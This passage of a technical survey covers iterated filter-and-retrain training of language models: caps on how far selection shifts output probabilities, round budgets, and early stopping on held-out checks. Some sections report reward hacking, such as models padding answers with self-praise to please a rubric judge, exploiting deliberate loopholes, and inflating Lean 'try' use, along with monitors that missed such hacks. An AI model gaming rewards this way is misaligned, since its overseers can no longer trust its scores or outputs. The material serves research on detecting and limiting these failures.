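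These runs are far outside the theorem's condition, which gets stricter as users choose more sharply. At the sharpness in the experiments, filtered data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training set, but in practice it made up 10 percent or more. The stability that Wei and colleagues observed therefore has another cause. One candidate is the selection step, which took 5,000 images from 10,000. If no image could be chosen twice, no type of image could more than double its share in a round, and at a 10 percent filtered share the simple recursion caps the ratio at about 1.1.

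Actual training may also have changed the model less than exact fit would. In one run with 80 percent real data, users strongly preferred aeroplanes. Given that preference, exact fit and unlimited choice would have raised aeroplanes to about 28 percent of the output and cut every other class to about 8 percent. Wei and colleagues give figures for four of the other classes, which ended between 9.7 and 11.3 percent.

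Their formula for unlimited choice also covers soft filters. With K unlimited, the final density ratio of an output is (1 − s)/(1 − s·m), where m is the factor by which selection multiplies its probability at equilibrium. This is R* with the actual multiplier instead of the worst case, 1/q. The ratio is always finite, so a soft filter has no sharp threshold, but the ratio can still be very large. Suppose harmful outputs have a reward 5 points higher than all others, and outputs are chosen in proportion to e^r. Even with 95 percent reference data, harmful outputs end up at about 4 percent of the total, because a 5-point gap can multiply a rare output's probability by nearly 150 in one round.

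Wei and colleagues also design the reference to keep each of four classes at 8 percent or more of the output, at the lowest cost, when images of those classes are expensive to collect. When an equal mixture of all ten classes made up 50 percent of the training data, all four classes missed the target, ending between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. At 80 percent, the same mixture met the target at a cost of 65,600 units. Their method produced a reference made up almost entirely of the four protected classes, which met the target with a third of the training data and a cost of 44,043 units.

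The method works because replay guarantees that probabilities stay at or above 1 − s times their reference values. Unlike the single-step bound, the method protects only the attributes that designers list in advance, and it does so by making the reference differ from the original distribution.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on mixtures of real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs, some of which people have filtered. If both models train on a high enough share of real data, the pair converges to a single stable state. The required share depends on how strongly the models influence each other and on properties of their loss functions. In the stable state, each model's alignment score differs from its value with purely real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data.

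More human selection does not always help in this setting. In one worked example, a text model and an image model learn from each other, and human selection pushes the text model in a direction that would improve its score if it were alone. After the two models interact, the score instead falls by half a point per unit of added selection. A weakness of the example is that one eigenvalue of the matrix coupling the models is about −1.64, so repeated retraining would move the pair away from the stable state at which the calculation is done.

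Their simulation with 24-dimensional Gaussian models gives better support. Filtering one model's data more heavily raised the other model's score when the coupling was weak and lowered it when the coupling was strong. They also report that more selection didn't always improve alignment in experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 image generators and pairs of small Qwen language models.

Zhang and colleagues measure average scores, but their setting also matters for the cap. If two models answer the same prompts, share a reference and each keep their filtered share below q, the recursion holds for the larger of their two ratios, and neither ratio can exceed R*. If one runs without reference data, its ratio can grow tenfold per round at q = 0.1, and part of that growth passes to the other. Suppose 1 percent of a careful developer's training data comes from a neighbouring loop that has collapsed onto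 the harmful set. The developer's model then produces harmful outputs at least 1 percent of the time, a thousand times the base rate in the worked example, even if its own filtered share is well below the threshold.

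## Limiting the number of rounds

Developers can also stop after a set number of rounds, which requires no reference data and no change to the filter or the loss. The kept fractions of successive rounds multiply, so developers first choose the smallest total kept fraction, Q, that they will accept. If they plan k equal rounds, each round must keep at least Q^(1/k) of its samples. No output then becomes more than 1/Q times as likely as under the base model.

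For a total cap of 10, the budget works out as follows:

| Rounds | Share kept in each round | Draws per kept example, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 32% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 56% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 79% | 12.6 |

Under exact fit, every row ends with the same model, which samples from the top tenth of the base model's outputs and has a mean rank of 0.95. A round limit can therefore match a single quantilization exactly. But a tight budget leaves little reason to repeat rounds, because splitting the selection saves at most 37 percent of the draws and each extra round requires another training run. The savings are large only when developers keep a tenth in each of four rounds, which raises the cap to 10,000.

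K must be a whole number in best-of-K, so a cap of 10 allows two rounds of best-of-3 (3 × 3 = 9) or three rounds of best-of-2 (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), but a fourth round of best-of-2 would exceed it. Developers who don't know how many rounds they will need can use half of the remaining budget, measured in logarithms, in each round. They would then keep 32 percent of samples in the first round, 56 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third, and the total would never exceed 10 however many rounds they ran.

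The cap covers every non-negative cost, and developers know it before training starts, but they must fix Q before they can use it to choose the number of rounds. Three rounds of best-of-2 allow an eightfold increase, while three rounds of best-of-100 allow a millionfold increase, so a round limit is only meaningful alongside a limit on how strongly each round filters. To choose Q, developers need a base rate and a tolerable rate. If the base model produces some harm once in 100,000 answers and they can accept one in 1,000, they can allow a factor of 100, which permits two rounds that each keep 10 percent of answers, or six rounds of best-of-2. For harms that nobody has measured, they know the factor but not the resulting rate.

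### Reading the budget from a training log

The same arithmetic gives the cap for a finished run, provided the log records how many samples each prompt had in each round and how many survived the filter. With a ranking filter, the cap is the ratio of samples to survivors, multiplied across rounds, so a prompt with 4 survivors out of 16 in each of three rounds has a cap of 64.

Averaging over prompts hides the worst cases. If a model passes the filter 98 percent of the time on half the prompts and 2 percent on the rest, the logged pass rate is 50 percent, which suggests a cap of 2. The actual cap is about 1 on the easy prompts and 50 on the hard ones.

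Samples discarded at random don't count against the budget, but those removed as duplicates do. If 8 of 32 samples pass and developers train on one of the eight chosen at random, the cap is 4, not 32, because a random choice doesn't favour any output. Suppose instead that 40 of 64 samples pass but contain only five distinct answers, and developers keep one copy of each. An answer that the model wrote once in 64 attempts now makes up a fifth of the training data, about 13 times its former share, although the cap calculated from the pass rate is only 1.6. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes runs that generate 64 solutions per problem and keep only the distinct correct ones.

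Sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, also matters. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, found that temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for drawing 10 to 100 samples from a model that had already been through several rounds. If a token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1 and one alternative is nearly certain, raising the temperature to 1.3 makes the token come up about once in 200 draws. So the counting argument starts from a distribution in which rare outputs are already more common.

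When the filter is a fixed pass/fail check, multiplying pass rates errs in the other direction and gives too high a cap. For example, pass rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent over three rounds multiply to 4.8 percent, which suggests a cap of 21. But correct answers began with 20 percent of the probability, so their total can grow at most fivefold. If training keeps their relative proportions, the cap is therefore 5, set by the first round's pass rate alone. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the model gives two answers equally often and the reward favours one, so that answer's probability can at most double. The KL divergence of best-of-n from this model stays below 0.69 nats for every n, whereas the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,024.

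Three recent systems show how a filter that looks like a pass/fail check can go on adding pressure:

- *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten formal proofs. It draws four simplifications of each proof, keeps the shortest correct one, and trains on it if it is at least 20 percent shorter than the input. The shortened proofs become the next round's inputs, so the standard rises each time. It also pairs each final proof with the original long one. The model reached that proof through several steps and might almost never write it in one, so the counting argument doesn't cover these pairs.
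- Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, keep proof steps that lead to a complete proof, then drop those that the current model finds most and least predictable. The second filter is relative to the current model, so it always has something to remove. If it removed a fifth of the steps in each of 24 rounds, it would add a factor of up to 212.
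- *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses one model, a running average of the model in training, to write the problems, judge the data and supply training targets. As this model changes from round to round, so does the standard for passing.

### How many rounds published systems ran

Singh and colleagues ran up to three rounds of ReST-EM on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem and keeping at most 10 correct ones. Their larger model's test accuracy was 41 percent after the second round and 41.9 percent after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3 percent, so the extra rounds gained up to 1.6 points with a similar total number of samples. Singh and colleagues suspect noticeable variance between training runs and lacked the resources to repeat them, so this gap may not be reliable. On the coding benchmark APPS, most of the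 gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both benchmarks, and they blame overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems against 7,500 for MATH.

Gulcehre and colleagues' original ReST needs a different count, because its threshold rises over several fine-tuning passes on the same samples. Any sample above the last threshold is also above the earlier ones, so the kept fraction for the round is the share of samples above the last threshold. The earlier passes don't multiply the cap, which is multiplied only when an updated model generates new samples.

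*Llama 2* went through five versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. Each time, developers sampled K answers per prompt from the latest model and trained on the one that their best current reward model ranked highest. They used only this method until V4, and afterwards they added reinforcement learning. Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, and when GPT-4 was the judge, the latest version won more than 60 percent of comparisons. But V3, which was trained only on samples from V2, became worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, the developers added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which they say fixed the problem.

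The longest runs come from theorem proving, where the loop is called expert iteration. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each proof, so the filter makes very few mistakes. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) ran eight iterations with improving results, and by the ninth model more than 90 percent of the training data was model-generated. *OptProver* (2026), which applies expert iteration to optimization problems, gained most in the first round and less in later ones.

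*Goedel-Prover* (2025) reports its training rounds in unusual detail. In each round, the developers drew 16 proofs for each formal statement, kept one correct proof at random, added it to a growing collection and retrained from the base model. On a fixed set of 140,000 statements, the number solved rose from 20,600 (15 percent) in the first round to 30,300 (22 percent) by the ninth. On the other statements, most of the increase in the number solved came from adding new statements. The total solved roughly doubled when the set grew from 882,000 to 1.64 million, but two further rounds on the larger set added only 3.2 and 1.4 percent. An earlier repeat round on 270,000 statements had added 25 percent, so repetition helped more while the prover was weak.

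Xin and colleagues ran dozens of rounds, with about 10 million proof searches in each. When performance stopped improving, they had the current prover solve all past problems again, discarded most of the resulting data, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. Scores dropped at first, then passed the previous peak. Their 7-billion-parameter prover solved 82.4 percent of the miniF2F test, a set of competition problems, compared with 73 percent for its predecessor. Each search explores many partial proofs, so the share of successful searches is a poor measure of how strongly the process selects.

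These reports explain the number of rounds by performance, not by a total amount of selection chosen in advance. The table below gives estimates of the effective selection budgets, assuming exact fit and, for the two pass/fail systems, a fixed standard that leaves the proportions of correct answers unchanged.

| System | Further assumptions | Effective Q | Cap on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
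| Singh and colleagues, 3 rounds | Base model solves the problem in 8 of 32 attempts | 1/4 | 4 |
| *Goedel-Prover*, 9 rounds | First prover solves the statement in 1 of 16 attempts | 1/16 | 16 |
| *Llama 2*, 4 rounds | Best-of-10, with each round's data replacing the last | 1/10,000 | 10,000 |
| *Llama 2*, 4 rounds | The same, but V4 trains equally on the best samples of all rounds | 1/2,800 | 2,800 |

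The best-of-10 figure is a guess. The report discusses sampling between 10 and 100 answers, and at 100 the third row would be 100 million. The first two rows can also be too low. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts has about a 28 percent chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts, and the logged pass rate would then usually be 1 in 32, giving a cap of 32 when the true cap is 100. Even so, nine rounds with a proof checker can use far less of the budget than two rounds of best-of-10 against a reward model, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how far a system has moved.

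Few published descriptions are detailed enough for a better estimate. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the literature poorly documents how developers choose prompts and reward models for rejection sampling and where they place it among other training stages.

### Rounds that the count misses

A limit on rounds covers only the rounds that developers count. *Goedel-Prover* took its first-round proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained the corresponding base model on them. The cap in the table is too low relative to that base model, because it may solve a statement far less often than the prover that supplied the proof.

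Restarting from the base model's weights does not reset the budget, because the training data still come from the latest model. When Xin and colleagues retrain from a base checkpoint, they use proofs by their most heavily selected prover, which descends from a checkpoint of an earlier system, *BFS-Prover* (2025), that had run its own expert iteration. Their retrained models do explore more widely than before, so a restart probably undoes some of the narrowing in practice, although the budget calculation does not include this effect.

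Selection can also pass from one model to another. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and fine-tuned the smaller versions on its selected answers. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions from the larger model's final round, and it did better than when it trained on its own solutions. Each case would appear in the smaller model's training log as a single round of supervised fine-tuning, but the smaller model takes on the whole density ratio that the larger one built up. Relative to the smaller model's own starting point, the ratio may have no cap, because that model might almost never have written those answers itself.

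The same gap appears across model generations. Suppose a developer lets each generation raise an output's probability by at most a factor of 10 over that generation's starting model, and trains each starting model mostly on the previous generation's selected outputs. After four generations the cap on the total increase is 10,000. A KL penalty with a moving anchor fails to limit total drift for the same reason. To hold the total at 10, the developer has to measure every generation against the original base model's probabilities. New pretraining data weaken the effect carried over from earlier generations, as replay does, but only to the extent that they contain fresh examples for the same kinds of prompt.

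### Reinforcement learning and accumulated density ratio

A round count is nearly meaningless in reinforcement learning, because a run may contain hundreds or thousands of small rounds of selection. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual procedure alongside RAFT. In each round, a copy of the current model writes a batch of answers, and several small updates to the model follow. Importance weights correct for the growing gap between the model and the copy, and clipping discourages large changes. The next round starts with a new copy.

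The reinforcement learning stage for the Llama 2 models lasted 200 to 400 iterations. If each iteration raised an output's probability by 3 percent, the total increase would be about 370-fold after 200 iterations and 136,000-fold after 400. The stage used a KL penalty toward the original policy, with a weight of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, on rewards rescaled to a standard spread. With a weight of 0.01, if one output scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 22,000. This penalty is too weak to limit drift usefully, so the length of the run probably limited it more. If the "original policy" was the rejection-sampling checkpoint, it already contained the drift from all earlier rounds.

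A limit on the number of rounds counts every training stage equally, but a single stage can change a model's behaviour a lot. After expert iteration, *Goedel-Prover* also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of correct and wrong proofs, and GRPO. Before these stages, the average proof contained 1.5 uses of `try`, a Lean command that carries on whether or not a step works. The average rose to 10.9 after DPO and 5.2 after GRPO. With a preference for shorter proofs added to DPO, it was 1.1.

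Other pipelines combine stages in the same way. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write formal program specifications with both expert iteration and reinforcement learning, and reports on reinforcement learning up to step 208. On one of its tasks, 29 to 52 percent of the groups of attempts had no successes in each period of that stage, so even a pass/fail reward could still push the model to improve.

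The accumulated density ratio, p_t(x)/p₀(x), is a better unit than the round because it doesn't depend on how developers divide the training. Its logarithm adds up across steps, rounds, stages and generations:

log(p_t(x)/p₀(x)) = Σ log(p_{i+1}(x)/p_i(x)), summed over every update.

A thousand updates that each raise an output's probability by half a percent add up to about 5 nats, a factor of about 147, whether developers log them as one stage or a thousand. Developers can compute this total by subtracting the output's log-probability under the stored base model from its log-probability under the current model. They don't need a record of the updates in between.

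It also supports a guarantee of sorts. Suppose developers draw 10,000 outputs from the current model and none has a ratio above 10. With 95 percent confidence, all outputs with a ratio above 10 then make up less than 0.03 percent of what the model produces. For any cost between 0 and 1,

E_t[c] ≤ 10·E₀[c] + 0.0003,

since the ordinary outputs cost at most 10 times what they did, and the others are too rare to add more than 0.0003. This is the single-step bound plus a small allowance for what the sample missed. Unlike a round budget, it requires no exact fit, but developers learn the answer only after training, and a harm that started at 1 in 100,000 could still reach 4 in 10,000.

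The test is very strict for long outputs. A ratio of 10 over a 1,000-token answer allows an average shift of only 0.0023 nats per token, and a harmless formatting change can reach that limit. Most real training runs would probably fail the test, whatever their effect on harm.

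## Early stopping on held-out metrics

A round limit ends the loop after a set number of rounds, whether the model is improving or getting worse. With early stopping, developers decide after each round whether to continue, using a measure that is not used in the filtering. They have the newly trained model answer prompts kept out of training, score the answers, and compare the result with earlier rounds. If the score has dropped by more than an agreed amount, they stop and return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), usually the one with the best score.

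Returning to an earlier checkpoint matters because further training often fails to repair a model that has over-optimized. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each time training a reward model on fresh preference data and then optimizing a small language model against it. A larger reward model stood in for human raters. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a model that had over-optimized did not recover, and its average score from the larger reward model stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Blending old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

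### Choosing a measure

A held-out metric can catch a flaw only if it gives low scores to outputs that the filter scored highly. The number of errors it shares with the filter therefore matters more than its accuracy on ordinary outputs. Suppose a second reward model flags 90 percent of the base model's harmful answers. If its misses are unrelated to the filter's mistakes, it will still flag about 90 percent after any number of rounds. But if it misses the harmful answers that the filter ranks highest, the loop makes those answers common, and the share of harmful answers it flags falls toward zero.

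Human ratings are the natural choice of held-out metric, but many reward models were trained on human ratings, so raters and reward models can both score a persuasive wrong answer too highly. Human ratings are also expensive, because measuring small differences in quality takes many labels.

A second model as judge is cheaper but may share the filter's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a language model as judge and added a bonus for a known flaw, such as self-praise. On a strict instruction-following test, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, against 33.3 for one trained without it. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard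 would have kept the model that was worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors the same flaws.

Test tasks with checkable answers have different kinds of errors than a reward model, but they cover only work that someone can verify. If the filter is itself an automatic checker, a held-out test that uses the same checker has the same loopholes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a way around this. It trains models on mathematics and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as a hint that contains the answer. It then counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward but fails once the loophole is removed, for example when the hint is wrong.

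Developers can also count known hacks. Because the count starts near zero, small increases are easy to detect, but it covers only the hacks on the list. In Wang and colleagues' six runs with hacking, the hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and in five of them its frequency rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. Two monitors that judged the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early and late outputs found all six, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Comparing outputs across checkpoints can therefore reveal drift that no single output shows.

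### Evidence that quality peaks before the score does

Early stopping assumes that true quality rises for a while and then falls as the proxy reward keeps climbing. The classic evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth, had it label pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

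R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1).

The best-of-n curve applies directly to filter-and-retrain. If each retraining fits the filtered data exactly, n multiplies across rounds, so each round of best-of-10 increases the effective n tenfold. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, equivalent to three such rounds, and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, equivalent to nearly five.

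They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. It only made the gold reward level off sooner, an effect they compare to early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, so the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Direct alignment methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also describes how often GPT-4 prefers these methods' answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that such methods performed best after 30 to 40 percent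 of the training data, then got worse as KL grew. Its own penalty held KL at about 30 nats, an effect it compares to early stopping.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

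where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew with √(log M), as the theory predicts.

In this account, KL beyond about log(pM) brings no further gain, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL, or one more round at q = 0.1. The law describes how the stopping point moves as data grow, but p and the constants are unknown, so developers still need a held-out measure to find that point. The law also covers only average quality, not rare harms.

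More recent work finds a similar decline when a language model grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the models' answers to separate test questions. This judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. On the medical task, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On the science task, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

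A fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the model changes, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their remedy, dropping random criteria from the rubric at each step, raised the science score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 percent, but raised the peak only from 67.5 to 69.8. In these runs, stopping near the peak without the remedy would have kept the score much higher than training on with it.

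Other runs get worse almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50, 44 and 33 percent at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose. The first drop could be chance because the sample is small, but the full run lost 43 points on a larger set of 320. The logged KL was below 0.01 at all three early checkpoints, so a developer watching only KL would not have noticed the problem. This resembles, in milder form, the failure that Kwa and colleagues prove possible, where KL is low and the proxy reward is high but there is no real gain.

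*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and co-authors in which true quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Stopping at the first decline would end the last kind of run too early.

### Rules based on declines

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for cloud platforms that run many training jobs. The platform stops a job when its held-out score falls at two checks in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulated jobs, the rule caught 99 percent of the over-optimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended about two thirds of the healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed 62 percent of the over-optimizing ones.

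Stopping after a single decline ended 127 jobs instead of 93, with more risk of false alarms, while requiring four declines stopped almost none. Checking every 5 percent of training saved 24 percent of the planned computation, but checking every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. The simulator gave every over-optimizing run a single peak followed by a decline, so the results show how well the rule copes with noise but give little evidence of how often real runs have that shape.

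Filter-and-retrain takes far fewer and larger steps. A loop with q = 0.1 gets one check per round, so waiting for two declines means training two rounds past the peak. Those rounds raise the cap on the density ratio 100-fold. They waste computation but do no other harm if developers return to the best checkpoint and discard everything the later models wrote. Adding those outputs to a growing training set would bring the later rounds' selection back into training.

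### A rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that uses a bound on the proxy's error instead of held-out scores during training. They represent a policy as a vector η that lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is the dot product of η with a reward vector. They measure the error of the proxy R₁ by the angle between its vector and that of the true reward, after removing the parts that no policy can affect. The developer supplies θ, an upper limit on this angle.

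Suppose a training step moves the policy from A to B. The step cannot lower the true reward if its direction is within 90° of every reward vector that lies within θ of the proxy. It must therefore be within 90° − θ of the proxy itself. The cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy is the gain in proxy reward, divided by the length of the step and the length of the proxy vector. Training should stop at the first step where

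(J₁(B) − J₁(A))/‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ·‖R₁‖,

where J₁ is the average proxy reward and the double bars denote length. Before that point, no true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen. If the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as training goes on, the policy at the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, the average loss of reward with the rule was 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward could fall, even when most possible true rewards would still rise.

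The worked example shows how strict this is. If each prompt is a single decision, the output distribution p_t takes the place of η. Suppose the base model's outputs are all equally likely and the proxy is their rank. For the step from round t to round t + 1, the left side of the inequality divided by ‖R₁‖ is then

√(3q(1 − q))·q^(1.5t).

At q = 0.1 this is 0.52 for the first round and 0.016 for the second, so the rule permits the first round if θ is at most 31° and the second only if θ is below 1°. In this setting, the cosine of θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across base-model outputs, so the first round is safe at a correlation of 0.85 or more and the second only above 0.9998.

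The rule's weak point is the estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Suppose the true reward equals the rank, minus 10 for each harmful output. The angle is then about 6°, and the rule correctly stops the loop after one round. But a developer who compares proxy scores with expert ratings on 3,000 base-model outputs has a 97 percent chance of seeing no harmful output. In that case the two scores agree perfectly, the estimated angle is zero, and the rule never stops the loop. Karwowski and colleagues note that if θ is too small, the worst case is as bad as with no rule.

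### How soon a check notices a rare harm

The same difficulty affects any check based on samples. In one example, a loop has q = 0.1, and reviewers check 3,000 outputs after each round and recognize every harmful one. The last column gives the average true quality if harmful outputs are worth 0 and all others are worth their rank.

| Round | Harmful outputs | Expected among 3,000 | Chance of finding any | Average true quality |
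|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.994 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 30 | nearly 100% | 0.990 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | 300 | nearly 100% | 0.900 |

A developer who stops at the first harmful output will stop after round 2 in about 70 percent of runs, when the rate of harmful outputs is ten times the single-step bound. Returning to the round 1 model brings the rate back to 1 in 10,000, which is within the bound. In another 26 percent of runs, the developer stops after round 1 and returns to the base model.

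A developer who watches average quality does worse, even with a perfect measure. True average quality peaks after round 2, so stopping there means releasing a model at ten times the single-step bound. The drop in round 3 is less than half a point out of 100, about 2.4 standard errors with 3,000 outputs, and a noisier measure could miss it. Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of reward model scores because averages on held-out prompts hide disagreement among the highest-scoring outputs. At high KL, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards moved apart again in every round.

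Returning to the checkpoint before the first alarm works in the example because of the harm's base rate. If that rate were 1 in 10 million, the first harmful output would usually appear after round 4, and the developer would return to round 3, where the harm is 1,000 times as common as in the base model. The check limits how often a harm occurs, to about 1 in 10,000 here, but not how much training multiplied it.

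Reviewers can find harms that later rounds would make common, with extra sampling but no extra review. Under exact fit with an unchanging ranking filter, the round 3 model's outputs will be distributed like the top 1 percent of the round 1 model's outputs. Developers can draw 300,000 outputs from the round 1 model and have people review the 3,000 with the highest reward. In the example, the reviewers would find about 30 harmful outputs before round 2 training. This review would miss harms below the cut, but further rounds of the same filter would remove those.

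### What a clean check guarantees

If a model produces a harm at rate δ, the probability that n independent outputs contain none is (1 − δ)^n. This falls below 5 percent once n reaches about 3/δ, so about 3/δ outputs without the harm rule out any rate above δ with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 such outputs, or 1,000 hours of review at two minutes each. Finding no harm in 3,000 outputs rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the single-step bound.

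A model at exactly the certified rate rarely passes. The round 1 model in the example produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it has only a 5 percent chance of producing 30,000 clean outputs. The base model passes 74 percent of the time. A developer who demands this certificate for every released model would usually release the base model. A test that tolerates a few harmful outputs is fairer but needs a larger sample.

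A certificate for one round also says something about the next. If a check certifies that p_t produces a named harm at a rate of at most δ, then under exact fit p_{t+1} produces it at a rate of at most

δ/q.

The average over prompts obeys the same limit, as long as the filter keeps a fraction q for each prompt. With 30,000 clean outputs from the current model and q = 0.1, the developer knows before the next round that the rate after it will be at most 1 in 1,000. Certifying the same rate afterwards takes 3,000 clean outputs, so the advance guarantee requires reviewing ten times as many. Developers who don't repeat the check have to divide by q again for each further round.

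This guarantee is weaker than the single-step bound in that it covers only harms the reviewers look for and recognize. If they catch half of the harmful outputs, the true rate can be twice the certified one. If they don't recognize a harm, the certificate doesn't limit its rate. The single-step bound also covers unnamed harms, but it limits only the increase over the base model, whereas a clean check gives an absolute rate.

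### Reusing the held-out set

A held-out measure becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose k checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with standard deviation σ. The best of the k scores exceeds the true score by at most σ√(2·log k) on average, which is 2.1σ for ten checkpoints. With 320 questions and an accuracy of 50 percent, σ is 2.8 points, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints will score about 4 points too high on average. Aouad and colleagues' limit on the reward gained within a KL budget has the same form, and they trace it to Russo and Zou's 2016 work on bias in adaptive data analysis. Yang and colleagues checked each run 30 times against the same questions, so their reported peaks are probably a little high, although errors at neighbouring checks are similar, which reduces the effect.

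The bias is worse when developers keep training models until one passes. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of producing no harmful outputs in a check of 3,000. Training 20 variants and checking each one is in effect best-of-20 selection on whole models, with the check as the reward. If all 20 have that harm rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

Developers can also make a held-out metric less useful by tuning the filter on its results. If they see which held-out answers failed and adjust the filter to reject similar ones, the metric becomes a less independent check on the filter. The known failures disappear from the held-out results, while variants that both the filter and the metric miss can continue to spread.

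The most direct remedy is to draw new prompts and outputs for every check. Sampling takes little effort, but reviewers have to start again each time. Developers should also fix the stopping rule and the number of checks in advance, and divide the permitted error among the checks. With ten checks and a combined error of 5 percent, certifying a failure rate below δ takes about 5.3/δ clean outputs per check, instead of 3/δ for a single check. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 53,000 outputs instead of 30,000. The number needed per check grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks.

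It also helps if the people who run the checks tell the training team only whether to continue or stop. If the loop ends at the first "stop", ten checks have eleven possible outcomes. By Russo and Zou's result, the selected model's score is then too high by at most σ√(2·log 11), or 2.2σ, on average. Publishing every score and failed example removes this limit, because the team can then adapt to the details.

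Developers can keep one held-out set that the training team never sees and use it once, for the final decision on the model they have chosen. If that model fails, the next candidate needs a new set, because retraining and testing on the old one again would make it part of model selection.

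## Whether the trained network respects the limits set on its data

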